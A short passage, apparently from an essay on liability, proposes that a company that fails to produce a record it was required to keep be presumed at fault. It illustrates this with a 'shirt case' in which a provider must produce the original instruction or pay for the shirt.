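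This arrangement needs the linked records that Luitel describes, but a company might withhold a record that would make it liable. A simple remedy is to presume a company at fault if it can't produce a record it had a duty to keep. In the shirt case, the provider would then have to produce the original instruction or pay for the shirt.
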